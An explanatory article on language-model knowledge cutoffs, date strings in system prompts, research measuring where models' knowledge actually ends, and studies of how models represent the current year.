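# Knowledge cutoffs, the current date and date-dependent behavior in language models

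## Training cutoffs, system prompts and the current date

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Most of what a model can state about the world comes from its training text, which ends at a date called the training cutoff. People use the model for months or years after that date. The software around the model often inserts the current date into hidden text at the start of each conversation so that answers can take it into account. Both the cutoff and the inserted date affect what the model writes, and people can easily mistake an error caused by one for an error caused by the other.

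### How a model learns, and why it stops

Developers train a model in two stages. The first, pre-training, runs the model over a very large body of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the piece that actually came next more probable. The model learns facts through these adjustments. If thousands of pages name the same person as chancellor of Germany, training makes the model more likely to produce that name after "the chancellor of Germany is". If a new chancellor takes office after the newest page was written, pre-training can't teach the model about the change.

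After pre-training alone, a model simply continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Post-training, the second stage, trains the model to follow instructions and converse. For Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) lists human feedback, the training of selected character traits, and "Constitutional AI", which trains a model against written principles, as post-training methods. Some post-training text can be newer than anything in pre-training, so a model's knowledge may not end at a single date.

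A released model's weights do not change after post-training. If a user tells the model a piece of news, this affects only the rest of that conversation. Anthropic trains on the conversations of users who have agreed to it, but it uses them to train other models, so the model that took part in a conversation does not learn from it.

Developers rarely make major updates to a model they have released, according to *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), because of the cost of retraining and the risk of catastrophic forgetting. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) calls retraining prohibitively expensive and notes that Wikipedia alone receives an edit about every two seconds. Limited rounds of extra training are cheaper but can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new material damages knowledge or skills the model already had.

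Customers who have tested their products on one set of weights also do not want the model's behavior to change overnight. Anthropic promises in *The next generation of Claude Models*, a page of its developer documentation, that a model version with a given date in its name is identical on every platform and does not change, so newer knowledge comes with a newer model.

### Claude Sonnet 4 from cutoff to retirement

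The reported cutoff is the date a developer gives as the end of a model's training data. For Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic gives two dates on the same documentation page, a "training data cutoff" of March 2025 and a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of January 2025, the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. On an earlier page, Anthropic gave March as the second date too. Readers will usually see the January date, because it appears in the model's system prompt and Pęzik and colleagues also treat it as the declared cutoff, but the newest training text is from March.

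A likely reason for the gap is that people keep writing about an event long after it happens. Text collected in March 2025 would contain a lot about the summer of 2024 but little about the previous three weeks. A model's knowledge of a particular source or subject may also stop earlier than the reported date. Cheng and colleagues call this earlier point the effective cutoff. They imagine a layperson asking for tax advice from a model whose advertised cutoff is 2023 but whose knowledge of the tax code dates from 2022.

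The later events in the model's history are easier to date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) gives the release date, and its *Model deprecations* gives the dates when the model's retirement was announced and took effect. Another date comes from GitHub (2026), whose programming assistant, Copilot, offered Claude Sonnet 4 among other models.

| Date | Event | Time since the end of January 2025 |
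|---|---|---|
| End of January 2025 | Reliable knowledge ends | None |
| March 2025 | Newest public web text in the training data | Up to 2 months |
| May 22, 2025 | Anthropic releases the model | Almost 4 months |
| April 14, 2026 | Anthropic gives notice of retirement | 14½ months |
| May 6, 2026 | GitHub's date for dropping the model from Copilot | Just over 15 months |
| June 15, 2026 | Retirement; requests to Anthropic's own platforms fail from here on | 16½ months |

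So the model's reliable knowledge ended almost four months before its release, and it then stayed in service for nearly thirteen months. If people used it evenly over that period, the typical question reached it about ten months after its reliable knowledge ended. The dates in the last rows also vary by seller, because Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own retirement schedules for the Anthropic models they offer.

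Retiring an older model shortens the gap between the end of the training data and the current date but doesn't close it. GitHub suggested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the replacement, and Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the end of that model's training data. A programmer who switched on May 6, 2026 moved from a model whose training data ended more than a year earlier to one whose data ended about eight months earlier.

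GitHub's notice shows that the company first set the removal for May 1 and then moved it to May 6. Anyone who still gave the first date after the change was wrong, though the same answer had been correct before. This is a staleness error, an answer that was right until the world changed. It can be harder to catch than an invented answer, which was never right, because old documents support the stale one.

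In a higher-stakes case, Pęzik and colleagues indirectly asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B-Instruct whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per deciliter in factory workers called for action. The European Union had made that figure its limit in February 2024. The model based its answer on older, less protective American thresholds and gave no hint that the rules might have changed.

### What the model reads in a session

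A session is one conversation or task run by one copy of a model. The model has no clock and, by default, no access to earlier sessions. Anything specific to the session, including the date, has to be supplied as text.

That text usually begins with the system prompt, which the provider or the application's developer places before the user's message and which the user does not normally see. Anthropic publishes some of its own in *System Prompts*. The prompt for Claude Sonnet 4 opens by naming the assistant and its maker, and the next line is "The current date is" followed by a placeholder. When a conversation starts, software replaces the placeholder with the actual date. This inserted text is the date string.

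Further down, the same prompt gives the end of January 2025 as the reliable cutoff. It instructs the model to answer as a well-informed person from that month would when talking to someone from the current date. The two dates are enough to work out how old the model's knowledge is. The prompt also instructs the model to tell the user that it cannot know about events after the cutoff, and neither to confirm nor deny the user's claims about them.

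The prompt also states that Donald Trump won the November 2024 election and took office on January 20, 2025. Both events fall before the reliable cutoff, so in principle the model should not have needed the reminder. Willison suggests in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* that a system prompt can often be read as a list of things the model used to do before it was told not to. In a later post he applied this to a similar line in the prompt for Claude 4.6, writing that without it the model would deny that Trump was president. Anthropic dropped the line for Claude 4.7, which has a reliable cutoff of January 2026.

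All of this concerns Anthropic's own website and apps. Developers can also send text to the model through the API, the interface that lets one program call another. Anthropic's updates to its system prompt do not apply there, and a developer who wants the model to have the date must generally supply it. Some other companies' models come with a chat template, which is code that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. The template may add a date automatically.

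The user's message follows the system prompt, and sometimes the model also receives text through retrieval, which means fetching documents, for example by web search, and giving them to the model before it answers. Claude Sonnet 4 could search the web from its release. A retrieved page can supply a fact from yesterday, but only to the session that fetched it, because retrieval doesn't change the model's weights. A model that can search may still give an outdated answer. Pęzik and colleagues note that the model may fail to recognize that a question depends on when it is asked, or the search may return only part of the relevant information.

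An invented example shows what the date string contributes. Suppose that a law firm runs an assistant on Claude Sonnet 4, without retrieval, and that the model receives this text:

> You are an assistant for a firm that handles visa applications. Answer briefly. The current date is Tuesday, March 3, 2026.
>
> My visa runs out on June 30, 2026. How many days do I have left, and has the renewal fee gone up this year?

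The firm wrote the first paragraph and a client typed the second. Without the date the text reads:

> You are an assistant for a firm that handles visa applications. Answer briefly.
>
> My visa runs out on June 30, 2026. How many days do I have left, and has the renewal fee gone up this year?

With the date string, the model can answer the first half of the question by subtracting dates, which gives 119 days. Without it, the model must ask for the date or estimate it. A model whose training text ends in March 2025 might reasonably guess March 3, 2025. It would then answer 484 days, and a client who relied on that answer could overstay. The date string doesn't make the second half of the question any easier, because it contains no information about fees and any change to the fee in 2026 came after the last training text.

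### Three problems that look alike

The visa question involves two separate failures. The model has no information about later events, such as the fee in 2026, because nobody had written about them when its training data ended. It also lacks the current date. Either failure can occur without the other. A model given the date string but no documents has the right day and an old fee, while one given this morning's fee table but no date may have the right fee and the wrong number of days. The title of *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) indicates that the information models have about the date is a research subject of its own.

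Date-dependent behavior is a separate problem, in which the model has the correct date and the task has nothing to do with time, yet the output changes when the date does. For example, the right program for sorting a list of names is the same in March and in December. If the model writes worse code under one date than under the other, outdated knowledge cannot be the cause, because the task doesn't depend on facts about the world. *Dating the Model* (2026) examines this possibility in the tests researchers use to rank models, where a system prompt may contain the date without the tester knowing.

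Some of a model's answers should depend on the date. A gardener who asks what to plant this month should get a different answer in April than in October. Date dependence is a fault only when the date should make no difference, and for some requests people will disagree about whether it should matter.

A tester can often tell these problems apart by changing one part of the prompt and keeping the rest the same. If adding a current document corrects a wrong answer, the model lacked the fact, whereas if stating the date is enough to correct it, the model lacked the date. To look for date-dependent behavior, the tester runs a task unrelated to time with several different dates in the prompt. Each date needs many runs, because models usually choose each next piece of text partly at random and the same prompt can produce different replies.

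The distinction also matters for repairs, because the obvious fix for one problem can leave another unsolved or even make it possible. Adding a date string to the prompt helps with the visa deadline but not the fee. It also means that the model's behavior can change merely because someone edits the date.

### Why one fault reaches many users

A hundred sessions of Claude Sonnet 4 all start from the same weights and therefore have the same training cutoff. If a firm uses them to advise clients and a fee went up in February 2026, no session has the new figure unless it appears in that session's text. A hundred human advisers would read different newspapers and hear about the fee on different days, so they would seldom all be out of date, and they could correct each other. According to Anthropic's prompt for the model, it does not retain information across chats, so one client's correction does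 not carry over to another client's session.

Users who open the same app on the same day are also likely to get the same date in the system prompt. If a particular date changed the model's behavior, the change would happen overnight for all of these users, with no new release to explain it.

When Anthropic adds a sentence about an election to its system prompt to correct a model's outdated information, the correction applies to every new conversation that uses that prompt. Developers who call the model through the API don't get that sentence and have to notice the problem themselves.

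Sessions still differ from one another. Randomness in word choice can lead one session to a right answer and another to a wrong one, some sessions search the web, and developers write very different instructions. The hidden text varies even within Anthropic's apps. A later edition of Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the version published for current models applies to some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use versions the company does not publish. The errors are therefore correlated rather than uniform, meaning that they occur together more often than they would if each session failed independently.

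## Where a model's knowledge actually ends

A reported cutoff gives the date of the newest training text, but not how much of the text is that new. Training text also comes from many sources, collected up to different dates, so a model can have different effective cutoffs for Wikipedia, news and share prices.

Even the reported cutoff date can depend on the source. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, Pęzik and colleagues give the developer's date as July 2024. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) lists June 2024 and cites OpenAI's own announcement. For Google's Gemma 3, the two papers give August and March 2024, respectively, and the March date comes from a third-party website.

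### Measuring familiarity with old pages

Cheng and colleagues introduced the effective cutoff in 2024 and measured it with perplexity, which expresses how surprised a model is by a text. The calculation starts from the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. For a text of n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a town's Wikipedia page read "The mayor is Ortiz" in 2019 and "The mayor is Chen" in 2023. If a model gives each of the four words in the older sentence a probability of 1/2, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 16, which is 2. If it gives "Chen" a probability of only 1/32 and the other three words in the newer sentence 1/2 each, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. The lower perplexity of the 2019 version indicates that it is more familiar to the model.

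To do this at scale, Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of 5,000 of Wikipedia's most heavily edited pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. They ran each model over the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of every version. For each month, they dropped the most extreme values and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The curves of these monthly averages often have a broad, shallow bottom, so they advise reading the result as a range of dates.

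The method gives the expected answer in a case where the right date is known. The Pile, a public collection of training text, contains a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, which its makers included three times to give it more weight. Three families of models trained on the Pile reached their lowest perplexity around March 2020.

By contrast, the training data of RedPajama, an open model from 2023, included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model's perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019, nearly four years earlier. Model size doesn't seem to explain such gaps, because small and large models trained on the same data had their lowest perplexity on versions from the same date.

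*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* repeated the measurement on five newer models from the OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families, all trained on data ending in December 2023. Their perplexity was lowest at dates between September 2018 and November 2020. Across 13 models, estimates based on perplexity missed the end of the training data by 2.7 years on average, compared with about ten months for estimates based on verb tense.

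That is a large error if the aim is to find the last training date, but perplexity on Wikipedia measures which version of the pages the model predicts best. RedPajama may well have learned facts from 2022, but its training data contained the 2019 wording far more often. When the two conflict, the model is more likely to produce the older fact.

### Why old text outweighs new text

Cheng and colleagues searched the training sets for an explanation. They indexed almost four trillion tokens, looked for passages that closely resembled Wikipedia pages, and matched each passage to the month whose version of the page was closest. They found two causes.

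One reason a model's knowledge can end earlier than its training data's collection date is that web collections include old pages. Most developers rely on Common Crawl, a public archive that periodically publishes large collections of web pages. A collection from 2023 contains whatever was online in 2023, including copies of Wikipedia pages that other sites made years before. In RedPajama's training data, over 80% of the Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. Falcon-RW, another open model, was trained without pages from Wikipedia's own site, but it still best predicted Wikipedia versions from around January 2020 because other sites had copied the pages.

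The other cause is a failure to remove duplicates. Developers try to delete repeated text before training, but their filters miss copies with trivial differences. Falcon-RW's data kept two versions of the page on the Qing dynasty whose matching passages differed only in their footnote numbers. Some exact copies also got through, including ten of the page on the actor Adam Sandler in RedPajama's web text. The official 2023 copy of each page typically appeared only once, so the older copies outnumbered it.

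Two versions of the Pythia model support this account. One was trained on the original Pile and the other on the Pile with duplicates removed. The second had an earlier effective cutoff, because deduplication removed the deliberate repeats of the March 2020 copy but left older versions scattered through the web text. Removing duplicates can therefore make a model's knowledge older, and a developer who wants it to be current can deliberately repeat the newest version.

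Perplexity has practical limits as a test. It requires the probability of every token, which companies that sell access to a model often don't provide, and a source that exists in many dated versions. A low perplexity also doesn't prove that the model will give the matching fact when asked.

### Asking about the news

Pęzik and colleagues asked models questions, so they didn't need probabilities. Their benchmark, LLMLagBench, appeared in November 2025 with 1,713 questions about events reported between 2021 and 2025, roughly seven for each week. They started from about 80,000 news items, used a language model to draft some 8,400 questions, and selected by hand the ones that nobody could have answered before the news broke. A typical question is on what date the actor Adan Canto died.

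Every model received the same instructions, including to write "I don't know" when it did not know the answer. Another language model then scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the reference answer, and on a sample of 500 its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators. The researchers used changepoint detection to look for dates at which the average score shifted. This method divides the scores into stretches with different averages and adds a break only when the better fit outweighs a fixed penalty, so the researchers did not have to choose the number of breaks in advance. They also tracked how often each model refused to answer.

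| Model | Developer's date | Model's own claim | Measured breaks | Refusals before the first break and after the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October or November 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 | 6.5% and 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 | 28.7% and 95.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 5.9% and 32.2% |

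Grok-4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, comes closest to having a single cutoff. Its average score stayed near 1.7 from 2021 until late 2024 and then collapsed over a few weeks, in line with the date that xAI gives. (Its own claim appears as October 2023 in one place in the paper and November in another.)

GPT-OSS-120B lost most of its accuracy on events starting ten months before its reported cutoff. It still answered about two thirds of the questions on later events, with an average score of 0.19. A user would get confident replies to questions that Claude Sonnet 4 would usually have declined to answer.

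Claude Sonnet 4's score fell in two steps, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained the model on text up to early 2023 and later added a more limited selection of newer material. If so, the model's knowledge becomes less complete almost two years before the January 2025 cutoff.

Their other results give some reason to doubt this explanation. Of the 35 models they tested, 13 from nine companies have a break in February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have finished a stage of training in the same month. They may have drawn on the same web data, or the questions may get harder from that month on. Grok-4 and GPT-4o have no break there, so the later questions were answerable, but harder questions could still have lowered other models' scores.

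### Different subjects, different cutoffs

A newer benchmark, from *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), allows comparisons between subjects. It tests models on 2,226 dated facts about the American economy from 1999 to 2026, including inflation rates, month-end share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. Models picked each answer from a short list, and guessing would succeed about 27% of the time. The researchers didn't count numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure. They placed the end of a model's knowledge at the last quarter in which the model's accuracy stayed above the midpoint between chance and its own level for 2015 to 2020.

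The table sets their results beside those from the news questions, where both teams tested the same model.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own claim | End of knowledge, financial facts | Breaks, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | October 2024 | Third quarter of 2024 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | None published | July 2024 | Third quarter of 2024 | Not tested |
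| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | First quarter of 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | Second quarter of 2021 | February and September 2023 |

A model's knowledge can end at different dates for different subjects, which a single reported cutoff doesn't show. Llama 3.3's knowledge of news extends to September 2023, three months before the cutoff Meta reports, but its knowledge of monthly financial figures ends around the middle of 2021. If asked for an exchange rate from 2022, the model would be close to guessing, even though that date is well before the reported cutoff.

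The exact quarters depend on where the researchers set the threshold. Lowering it moved the estimates for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 by at most a quarter, but GPT-4o's result was much less stable. The method also fails on models with too little knowledge. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from February 2026, scored close to chance across the whole period, so there was no drop to locate.

### Why models misstate their own cutoff

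A model has no record of its own training to look up. When a user asks for its cutoff, the model produces a likely answer from what its training text and prompt contain about cutoffs. Pre-training text can't describe a model that doesn't exist yet, but it can contain a great deal about older ones.

This may explain GPT-OSS-120B's answer. September 2021 is the date OpenAI gives for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much earlier model, and OpenChat 3.5, from a different developer, also gives that date as its own. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS-120B's answer could instead come from very cautious post-training or a poor ability to assess its own knowledge. Nobody has tested which explanation is right.

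For the 23 models where they had both a developer's date and the model's own claim, the claim was earlier in 17 cases, the same in six and never later. All four Meta models gave the date that Meta publishes, which could have come from post-training or from hidden text. Llama 3.3's answer matches Meta's documentation but is still a poor guide to the model's knowledge of finance.

Models are also unreliable at reporting whether they know individual facts. Qian and colleagues ran a version of their test in which each possible value appeared twice, once with the statement "I know this value" and once with a statement that the model was guessing. GPT-5 claimed to know 38% of the facts, although it had picked the right value for 76% of those that counted toward its score. Llama 3.3 overclaimed, and kept claiming knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy had dropped.

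### Are the last months thinly covered?

Claude Sonnet 4's reliable cutoff may fall two months before the end of its training data because people had not yet written much about those last months. To test this explanation directly, researchers could count the documents in an open training set that discuss each month's events, then check whether a model trained on that set is more accurate about months with more documents. None of these studies ran this test, so the evidence is indirect.

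OLMo 2 is an open model whose training data outsiders can inspect. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* counted phrases of the form "In 2015" in samples of its pre-training text. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of training and 2010 in the second, although the text runs to 2023. The researchers also had the model, before any post-training, complete sentences about recurring facts such as the most recent Olympic host or Nobel laureate. It gave the answer that was current at its cutoff for 4% of the prompts and an outdated answer for 81%.

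These figures show how much influence older text has, but they don't isolate the last few months. A 2016 article in which Rio de Janeiro is the most recent Olympic host stays in the training data after Tokyo has held the Games. A model could therefore give an outdated answer even if its data covered the latest Games thoroughly.

Other results suggest that training data is not scarce just before the cutoff. The same paper scored sentences such as "The election was contentious in 2019" with different years filled in. In all six models, the probability rose until the year of the cutoff and then dropped sharply. Grok-4's news scores also stayed high almost until the end. However, a yearly measure would miss a shortage confined to the last quarter, and xAI may have collected its data differently from other companies.

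Changepoint detection doesn't resolve this either, because it fits flat stretches to the scores and would therefore show a gradual decline as one or more sudden steps. Claude Sonnet 4's weaker results for 2023 and 2024 could be such a decline. Thin coverage remains a plausible explanation, but the size of its effect is unknown and probably differs between models and subjects.

### Knowledge from after the reported cutoff

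People who want current information worry that a model's knowledge ends too early, while researchers who test forecasting worry that it ends too late. These researchers often ask a model to "predict" events that have already happened, and the test is worthless if the outcome was in the model's training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns against relying on reported cutoffs to rule this out. Developers publish a cutoff to tell users when answers become unreliable, not to guarantee that the training data contains nothing newer.

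The reported cutoff date may cover only the pre-training text, while the developer keeps collecting human ratings of the model's answers for post-training. Those ratings can contain small amounts of later information. A system prompt can add more, as when Anthropic tells a model who won an election.

Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o, which has a reported cutoff of October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. It answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they stated in the system prompt that the model's cutoff was November 2023, it correctly replied that the two had met in San Francisco on November 15, a date that had become public only on November 8. They caution that this doesn't prove a leak, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October and the model could have guessed the day.

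GPT-3.5 Turbo may also have partial knowledge of the seven months after its stated cutoff. OpenAI gives that cutoff as September 2021, and Pęzik and colleagues found one break in that month and another in April 2022. The release date is the only firm limit, provided that the weights stay fixed and no later system prompt adds news. For forecasting tests, Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a margin of a few months after the reported cutoff.

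### Refusals that hide knowledge

The GPT-4o example also shows a weakness in any test that accepts "I don't know" as an answer. Post-training can teach a model to decline questions about events after a certain date even if its weights contain the answers. On the news questions, a model that declines for this reason scores as low as one that doesn't know the answers.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash may be affected in this way. Google gives January 2025 as its cutoff, but the last measured break came in June 2024, and the model refused 99% of questions about later events. The break is much closer to the model's self-reported cutoff of July 2024 than to Google's date. This would happen if the model had learned to stop answering questions about events after about that time. Sparse training data for late 2024 would produce the same pattern, and refusal rates alone can't show which explanation is right.

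Requiring a model to answer can reveal some knowledge that it would otherwise disclaim. In the financial test, GPT-5 disclaimed knowledge of 46% of the facts from before its measured cutoff, but when it had to choose a value for those facts, it was right 75% of the time. For facts after the cutoff, which it always disclaimed, it was right 33% of the time, not far above chance. In one case, it denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then gave the correct price, $55.51, as a guess.

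Forced choice also has limits, since a model may recognize the right figure in a list without being able to produce it unprompted, or may reach the right value by extending a trend without having seen it. Lucky guesses are less likely with free answers but still possible. In a study by Pęzik and colleagues, a model that readily attempts questions about events after its cutoff got full marks on 20 of 252, through guesses or mistakes by the grading model.

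For many purposes, a tester can check each fact separately instead of relying on a single end date. *FutureBench* (2026) studies what models do when a supplied document conflicts with what they know. It uses 1,827 questions about events from before the reported cutoffs of the models tested on them and 1,802 about later events. It first tests the model on each question without the document to see whether the model can answer it. This avoids assuming that a model knows everything before its cutoff, but a refusal can still be mistaken for ignorance unless the prompt requires an answer.

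## How models represent dates and the current year

The end of a model's training data does not determine which year the model treats as the present. One way to find that year is to ask the model. Another is to check where it switches from the past tense to the future tense when it writes about different years. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, by Suze van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford University, compares the two methods. After post-training, the answers usually agree to within a year or so, but they seem to depend on different processes inside the model, and changing one often doesn't change the other.

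### Two definitions of the current year

The associative current year is the year at which a model's verbs switch from past to present or future tense. To measure it, the researchers give the model the unfinished sentence "In [year] there" for a range of years and record the probability of five next words. They add together "was" and "were" for the past, and "is", "are" and "will" for the present and future. The associative current year is the first year y for which

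p(was) + p(were) < p(is) + p(are) + p(will)

With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Year in the prompt | was | were | is | are | will | Past total | Present and future total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| 2023 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 2024 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
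| 2025 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.82 |

The past total first falls below the combined present and future total in 2024, so this model's associative current year is 2024. Present and future are combined because English often uses the present tense for future events, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". The remaining probability in each row belongs to other words.

The declarative current year is the year a model states when asked. The researchers measure it with ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", taking the model's most probable answer to each and averaging the results. Models without post-training get sentences to complete instead, such as "Today, the year is".

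### Tense follows the pre-training text

The associative current year, an estimate based on verb tense, came closer than perplexity to the end of the training data, with an average error of 0.85 years against 2.71. It was tested on 13 models without post-training and was correct for four, one year early for six, two years early for two and one year late for OLMo2-7B. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error only slightly, to 0.75 years, and gave January 2029 for OLMo2-7B, five years too late.

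Old web pages probably distort the tense measure less than they distort perplexity, because a page from 2016 is unlikely to contain a sentence that begins "In 2022 there". Most sentences about 2022 come from people writing shortly before, during or after that year, and the tense they used depends on when they wrote.

Counts from the training data support this link. Van Adrichem and colleagues searched samples of OLMo 2's pre-training text for "In [year] there" followed by one of the five verbs, and applied the same definition to the counts. The switch fell in 2020 in the first stage of pre-training and in 2024 in the second, which used a smaller, more selective collection. The switch also moved later in both OLMo 2 models, from 2021 to 2023 in one and from 2022 to 2024 in the other.

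The result also holds for other sentences, including ones in which the verb comes before the year. It does not hold when the prompt names an event instead of a year. Given "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", OLMo 2 models favored the past tense, although those Games took place in 2026 and the training data ended in 2023. So the associative current year describes how a model handles written years, but not necessarily how it places events in the past or future.

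### The stated year settles in post-training

Before post-training, OLMo2-1B did not consistently state any one year as the current year. Its answers to the ten prompts averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and it gave its preferred year a probability of only about 6%. Some prompts asked for the opening of a story, which could be set in any year, and this may have added to the spread. The first step of post-training was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example conversations. After this step, it answered 2023 to every prompt, with an average probability of 60%.

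Fine-tuning could have this effect by teaching the model to answer questions, or by showing it conversations that mention particular years. Van Adrichem and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by retraining OLMo2-1B on altered conversations. In one version, they deleted every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data. The resulting model still gave the same answer to every prompt, but that answer was 2021, with a probability of only 19%. In eight other versions, they kept all the examples and shifted the years by a fixed amount. Adding 200 years made the model give the year as 2223, and seven of the eight models gave exactly the intended year.

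Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions makes its answer about the current year consistent, and the years in the fine-tuning conversations largely determine which year it gives. A developer who fine-tunes a new model on old conversations could therefore make it state a year that is too early, even if its pre-training text is recent.

### Swapping activations and knocking out layers

To look for the processes behind the two years, the researchers changed OLMo2-7B's internal calculations as it ran. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. If changing certain activations changes the next word, those activations help cause the model's choice.

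One test swaps part of the activations between two prompts:

1. The researchers run the model on "In 1985, there" and save the activations at one layer for the last token of the year.
2. They run it on "In 2060, there" and stop at the same layer and token.
3. They replace one component of the 2060 activations with the same component from the 1985 run, then let the model continue.
4. They check whether the verb changes from future to past tense.

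The component is a direction in the space of possible activations, which a search procedure finds from thousands of pairs of prompts. If h is a list of activations and r is a direction of length one, the swap is

new h = h(2060) + r × [r · h(1985) − r · h(2060)]

The product r · h measures how far the activations extend along r. If the product is 2 in the 2060 run and −3 in the 1985 run, the swap moves the activations back five units along r and leaves everything else unchanged.

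The researchers found a single direction that controlled tense in this way from layer 4 to layer 22. A random direction gave the intended tense only 14% of the time, which matches the share of pairs where both prompts already called for the same tense. The search failed completely on a copy of the model with random weights. Swapping in a number from a sum, such as the 1945 in "7 * 8 + 1945 is", worked in more than 90% of cases in early layers but in 15% by layer 24. The direction seems to track four-digit numbers in general in early layers and years in particular in later ones.

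In a second test, the researchers set the output of one type of component to zero across five consecutive layers at one token, then measured how much the prediction changed. For the tense prompt, the largest changes came from zeroing early layers at the year and late layers at the final word. This resembles how models recall facts such as a country's capital, where early layers process the country's name and later layers carry the answer to the end of the sentence.

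Knockouts showed no such pattern for the declarative year. The influential tokens and layers differed among the prompts "What is the current year?", "Current year:" and two similar ones about today's date. The first token often had the largest effect even when it was unrelated to time, probably because models attend heavily to the first token of any text.

This is limited evidence for two mechanisms. For the declarative year, the researchers relied on knockouts, which could miss information that the model stores in several places at once. The two years may still have something in common, even though the researchers found no shared location. Attempts to change each year separately provide a more direct test.

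### Trying to move the year

Van Adrichem and colleagues tried to move OLMo2-1B to target years between 1900 and 2250. They stated the target in the system prompt, fine-tuned on conversations with shifted years, or edited a small part of the weights directly. The table gives the declarative year first and the associative year second.

| Target year | System prompt, after training with a date prompt | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Weight edit aimed at the declarative year | Weight edit aimed at the associative year |
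|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988, 2022 | 1988, 2020 | 1988, 2023 | 2023, 1988 |
| 2017 | 2017, 2020 | 2017, 2020 | 2017, 2022 | 2022, 2017 |
| 2041 | 2041, 2024 | 2041, 2040 | 2041, 2020 | 2023, 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058, 2030 | 2058, 2050 | 2058, 2022 | 2023, 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223, 2023 | 2223, 2022 | 2223, 2020 | 2022, 2223 |

The system prompt worked best on a model whose fine-tuning examples included the line "The current year is 2023". Across 351 target years, this model stated the right year in 94.6% of cases, but its verbs switched tense at the right year in only 1.7%. (A table elsewhere in the paper gives 94.0% and 2.0%.) The year at which the verbs switched, called the associative year, stayed between 2019 and 2030 for every target, so the few matches may be targets that were already close. Without the date line in fine-tuning, the model stated the right year only about half the time.

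Weight edits provide the best evidence for separate mechanisms. An edit aimed at the declarative year barely moved the associative year, and an edit aimed at the associative year left the declarative year at 2022 or 2023. If both answers came from one stored year, either edit should have changed both. The researchers reported each edit separately, so it remains unclear whether both would work in the same model.

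The results vary more between other models. With only a system prompt, Qwen3.5-27B stated the right year for every target and switched tense at the right year for 53.3% of them, the highest tense score in the study. Qwen3.5-9B also stated every year correctly, but got the tense right for only 1.1%. Gemma 3 4B scored 39.9% on tense and 23.1% on the stated year. Gemma 3 27B scored lower on tense than Gemma 3 4B, so size doesn't explain the pattern.

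These scores count only exact matches, so a model that shifts its tense most of the way gets no credit. The claim that prompting leaves the associative year almost unchanged is well supported for OLMo2-1B but too strong for the largest Qwen model. The study did not test the much larger models behind commercial assistants.

### What a probe shows

Earlier researchers had already found detailed information about time inside language models, most of it about the dates of people, works and events. A common tool is the linear probe, a formula that estimates a quantity from a model's activations:

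estimated year = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The h values are the activations, and researchers choose the weights w and the constant b that give the best estimates on a set of examples. They then test the formula on new examples. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark fitted probes to Llama 2's activations at the end of a name or headline to estimate when a historical figure lived or a news story appeared. A small neural network, which is a more flexible probe, did hardly any better, so a weighted sum captures nearly all the date information that the network could find.

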